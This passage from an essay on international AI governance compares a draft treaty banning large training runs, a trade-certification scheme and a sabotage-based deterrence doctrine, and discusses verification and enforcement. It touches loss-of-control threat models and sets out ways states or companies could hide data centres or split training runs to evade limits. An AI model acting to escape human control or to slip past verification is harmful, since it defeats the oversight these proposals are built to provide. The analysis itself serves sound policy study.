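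A country that adopts a strict rule can also lose its lead in AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If just the United States and China paused, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Governments that expect this have a reason to keep their own rules weak. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warned of a race to the bottom between states, like the one between companies that cut safety work.

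Researchers have proposed to deal with this through a treaty, through trade restrictions and through threats of sabotage.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher and colleagues at the institute wrote the full text of a treaty to prevent this. The treaty limits the number of calculations in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

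| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 calculations | No oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, as further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the training computation that makes a company a frontier developer in California. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, used about three times the permitted amount. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

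The treaty also covers any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to gather these clusters into declared facilities and register each chip's type and location, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

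Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations but two years to reach 10^24. Few people own that many chips, and those who own fewer could not practically break the ban.

A hidden data centre is a much greater danger. Intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. If those 1,000 chips ran as efficiently as the cluster of 16, they would reach the banned 10^24 operations in about 12 days. A site with 10,000 would reach 10^26 in about four months. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill 66 sites of that size.

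### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on calculations gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If this continued for three years, less than one H100 chip could do what 16 can do now, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of improvement by itself.

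The treaty would therefore prohibit or closely monitor research into more efficient chips, training across scattered sites, and better ways of training general-purpose AI. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would punish violations at home, while American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough to make this feasible.

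Governments have controlled dangerous knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restricting AI research could also stop some alignment research.

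The halt might last for decades, compared with less than six years under the best common rule in Gan's model. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough.

In August 2025, they assumed that inspectors could concentrate on training, because existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is already out of date, because AI now helps to build its successors. A treaty signed today would also have to control what existing models do, which is harder to check than whether someone is training a new one.

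### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first two members. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

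Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling it on Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined the treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could order an inspection, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. Trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans would normally come before force. As a last resort, a member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have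 to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

To leave the treaty, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness because China and the United States could each block inspections of sites on their own territory. Neither could expect the Council to find the other guilty, so each would have to rely on its own spies and on the clause that lets any member attack a violator without the Council's prior approval. The treaty would therefore depend on a threat of sabotage or force between the two countries that matter most.

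### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues proposed using access to trade to enforce AI standards. Under their plan, states would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries.

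The standards might require each country to license models trained with more than 10^24 calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. They would then allow licensed training runs that the draft treaty would ban.

The plan copies three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the European Union have similar policies. The International Maritime Organization audits countries' oversight of shipping, and ports may detain or turn away ships from countries that fail. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, judges whether a country's laws work in practice and publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

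Whether a country gains by joining depends on how many others have joined. Suppose a country exports $40 billion of AI-assisted goods a year, earns a tenth of that as profit, and would have to spend $2 billion a year to meet the standards. It should join only if certified countries buy more than half of its exports, because exclusion would then cost it more than $2 billion a year in profit. The plan therefore needs a few large markets from the start, and Trager and colleagues accept that if one left, others could follow in turn.

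Punishing a violator usually harms the punisher too, so each state prefers to leave it to others. Trager and colleagues propose making certification conditional on enforcing the trade restrictions, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. They cite a 2022 study that found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

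Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Countries with frontier developers would do their own inspections, so foreign officials would see fewer trade secrets. The people setting the standards might still need to know about the latest algorithms, which some governments would refuse to share.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Officials can easily tell which country an airline comes from, but not which AI model helped to design a car part. They would have to trace AI through the supply chain, as certifiers do with sustainably harvested wood. The plan also leaves out military and intelligence projects, so a government could move the work it most wanted to hide into them. The United States and China are difficult to exclude because both are huge markets, American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and China makes some of its own. The great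 powers also share an interest in safe airlines, whereas each may want to be the first to have powerful AI.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can restrain each other without a treaty. They reason that a state approaching superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it may keep control of the system and dominate them, or lose control, which threatens everyone. They therefore expect the rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that foresees this has little reason to try.

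The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and believe it already describes relations between the great powers. A state would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

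For the threat to work, several things have to be true:

- Rivals discover the project in time.
- They are able to disable it.
- They can tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI.
- Each side knows what would provoke an attack and how far the other would go.
- The people in control of large numbers of chips are rational enough to be deterred.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue most convincingly for the second condition. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. To support the other conditions, they want states to agree on inspections, announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and keep chips away from terrorists.

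The chance of success has to be very high if the prize is large. Let q be the chance that rivals stop the project in time, V the value of dominance and C the cost of a failed attempt. A state that cares only about these will go ahead if

(1 − q) × V > q × C

If the gain from dominance is ten times the loss from failure, the threat works only when q is above 91%. A hidden project could easily push q below that, especially as better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs. Better security would also lower q. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists and insiders. But they think keeping out a superpower would be impractical, and that trying would make escalation more likely. Laws that make developers protect their models from theft could therefore weaken this kind of deterrence if the protection were strong enough to keep out rival states.

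Another problem is where to draw the line. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI research that runs with no human involvement. But a company might hand over 60% of its research to AI, then 80%, then 95%, without announcing the final step. A rival state may act too late if it waits for proof, but acting on suspicion could mean attacking a company that is only improving its chatbot.

Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough to hide an attack. A state whose training run fails may therefore mistake an attack for bad luck and try again, or blame a foreign government for an ordinary fault. An open attack is a clearer warning but invites retaliation. The usual precedents are the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June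 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them. Each might therefore doubt that the other would bomb its data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that bombing would probably be unnecessary, since cyberattacks could do enough damage. They see the standoff as a temporary period in which fear of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. They reject voluntary moratoriums because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and because states will break a treaty that isn't backed by force. The draft treaty, however, is backed by force. It also sets numerical limits and a complaints procedure, which would make accidental war less likely than if each government privately decided when to attack.

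### What inspectors could check now

Both the treaty and the standoff work better if each side can see what the other is doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Some recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which can support a claim about a calculation without revealing the data. This already works on a limited scale for less sensitive tasks, but the most sensitive ones would require heavy investment in secure data centres.

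Lawfare explains how such methods could help with a treaty. An American company could run an agreed program on its private records and show China the result. China could be sure that the agreed program had run on the right data, without seeing the data.

Inspectors also have simpler methods. Scher and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, and repeating some of the declared calculations to check that the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model.

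*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) looks at how the two countries could use such tools. Governments first have to turn a broad aim into a claim that someone can check. For example, "this model is safe" is too vague, but "this site has not performed a training run above 10^24 calculations" is specific enough. Shih and colleagues discuss verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and think the three would complement each other. Some methods are more mature than others, but all need further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

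*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, concluded that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues expect chips that can securely monitor themselves to take two to five years, longer than the whole race in Gan's baseline, so inspectors would have to be on site until then.

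Technical checks alone would not be enough. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends combining them with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. A United Nations brief adds that self-reporting by developers cannot replace outside oversight. Outside oversight has some support in China too. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from a Tsinghua University centre, calls for records of what a model has done that nobody can secretly alter and that are not held by the developer alone.

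Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. The United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, a treaty that limited nuclear weapons. The IAEA now uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

The United States and China have much less to build on for AI. In 2024, they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes new government talks on AI safety as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. IFP wants the United States to use these talks to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI. Trump's later refusal to work with China on AI safety makes this less likely for now.

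### Proving that nothing is hidden

Inspectors can show that a declared data centre is obeying the rules, but they can't rule out an undeclared one. The same problem arose with nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to support a complete ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

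The draft AI treaty allows 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. If one of 500 suspicious buildings contains a secret data centre, 20 random visits have a 4% chance of finding it. If spies can narrow the list to 50, the chance is 40%. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. If a year of 20 visits to buildings on the shorter list finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 6%. If the chips could move between visits, a second clean year would lower the estimate to about 4%, and further clean years would never bring it to zero.

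More inspections would reduce doubt about whether states are complying with a treaty, but would also reveal more of their secrets. Daley argues that AI makes this trade-off harder. Better AI can find signs of cheating in smaller amounts of data, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, so states may decide to share less. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more checks.

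He also considers a less ambitious agreement in which each side must declare its large training runs and let the other monitor them, with no limit on the size of the runs. This would reduce the risk of a surprise without requiring either country to slow down. But a leading country that expected its advantage to last would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Enforcement inside China

A government can sign a treaty in good faith and still fail to enforce it. Many treaty proposals rely on independent national regulators, but Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, and either may decide that a successful company matters more than a rule. Local officials also have reason to protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and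 disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A local government proud of its AI laboratory might similarly delay inspections.

A company could also evade the limits without official help. It could buy smuggled chips, train several models, each just small enough to avoid scrutiny, and later combine them into a more capable system. If its internal safety committee had little power, nobody inside would stop it.

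China's civil nuclear industry offers a more promising model. The IAEA inspects sites there alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. The arrangement depends on technical competence and outside checks, and doesn't require the regulators to be politically independent. An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement. It could also describe the role of foreign experts in the provinces as training and technical support, which local officials would find easier to accept.

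The national government's interests may change as well. While China depends on foreign chips, it has a strong reason to stay in an agreement that gives it access to them. Once it can make enough advanced chips itself, it will lose less by leaving. Early benefits, such as influence over the institutions or a share of the profits from safe AI, might give it other reasons to stay.

The United States can withdraw from agreements too, as it did in 2019 when it left a treaty on medium-range missiles, accusing Russia of breaking it. Chinese negotiators could also point out that Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI safety.

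### Handing the lead to a rival

As quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President Vance said he didn't know whether the United States might pause if the risks became intolerable. He wondered whether China would carry on. That is a good objection to the United States pausing alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that limits both countries and lets each check on the other.

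Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up America's technological lead. They think a 10% chance of extinction should persuade any government to accept this. But whether it would depends on how much worse leaders think catastrophe is than losing. Suppose a leading country has an 80% chance of winning if the race does not end in catastrophe. Winning is worth 1 to it, losing is worth 0 and an agreement is worth 0.6. If its leaders regard catastrophe as just as bad as losing, a race with a 10% chance of catastrophe is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is more than the agreement is worth, so they will race. They will prefer the agreement only if they think catastrophe is more than 1.2 points worse than losing.

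A country with only a 20% chance of winning would prefer the agreement in either case, so the leading country is harder to persuade. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders could accept a double-digit risk of losing control, reasoning as some did in the Cold War with the slogan "Better dead than Red".

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a different reply, which does not require leaders to fear extinction. If rivals would sabotage an attempt at dominance, the leader's chance of winning is lower than it looks. In the example, the agreement is the better choice if that chance is below two thirds.

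Governments could also start with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with joint declarations and research on verification. The two countries would then tell each other about large training runs before negotiating limits. This would show whether each side kept small promises before either risked its lead. But it would take time, and Scher and colleagues warn that controls get harder as chips spread and algorithms improve.

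### Power at the centre

The draft treaty would give the United States and China great power over everyone else's AI. They could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members. They would receive all the information the technical body collected, and their inspectors could refuse permission for any training run above 10^22 calculations. The treaty also allows for devices that would let the Council switch off chips remotely. A government that already watched its critics could use the monitoring of researchers to watch those critics more closely.

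Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and that a halt would give governments time to prevent this. To limit abuse, they propose transparency, narrowly defined powers and control by several countries.

Their reply is convincing only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is decades away, the treaty would create a large surveillance system long before the danger it was meant to prevent. The vetoes would stop the United States and China from using the treaty against each other, but not from agreeing on terms that kept every other country behind.

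Trager and colleagues would spread power more widely. National regulators would inspect their own companies, and the board would include countries without frontier developers as well as technical experts and civil society groups. But the most advanced countries might not join without guaranteed seats like those they have at the IAEA. A larger board would be slower to agree on new limits, and in the meantime a country could leave the organisation and lose only its access to trade.
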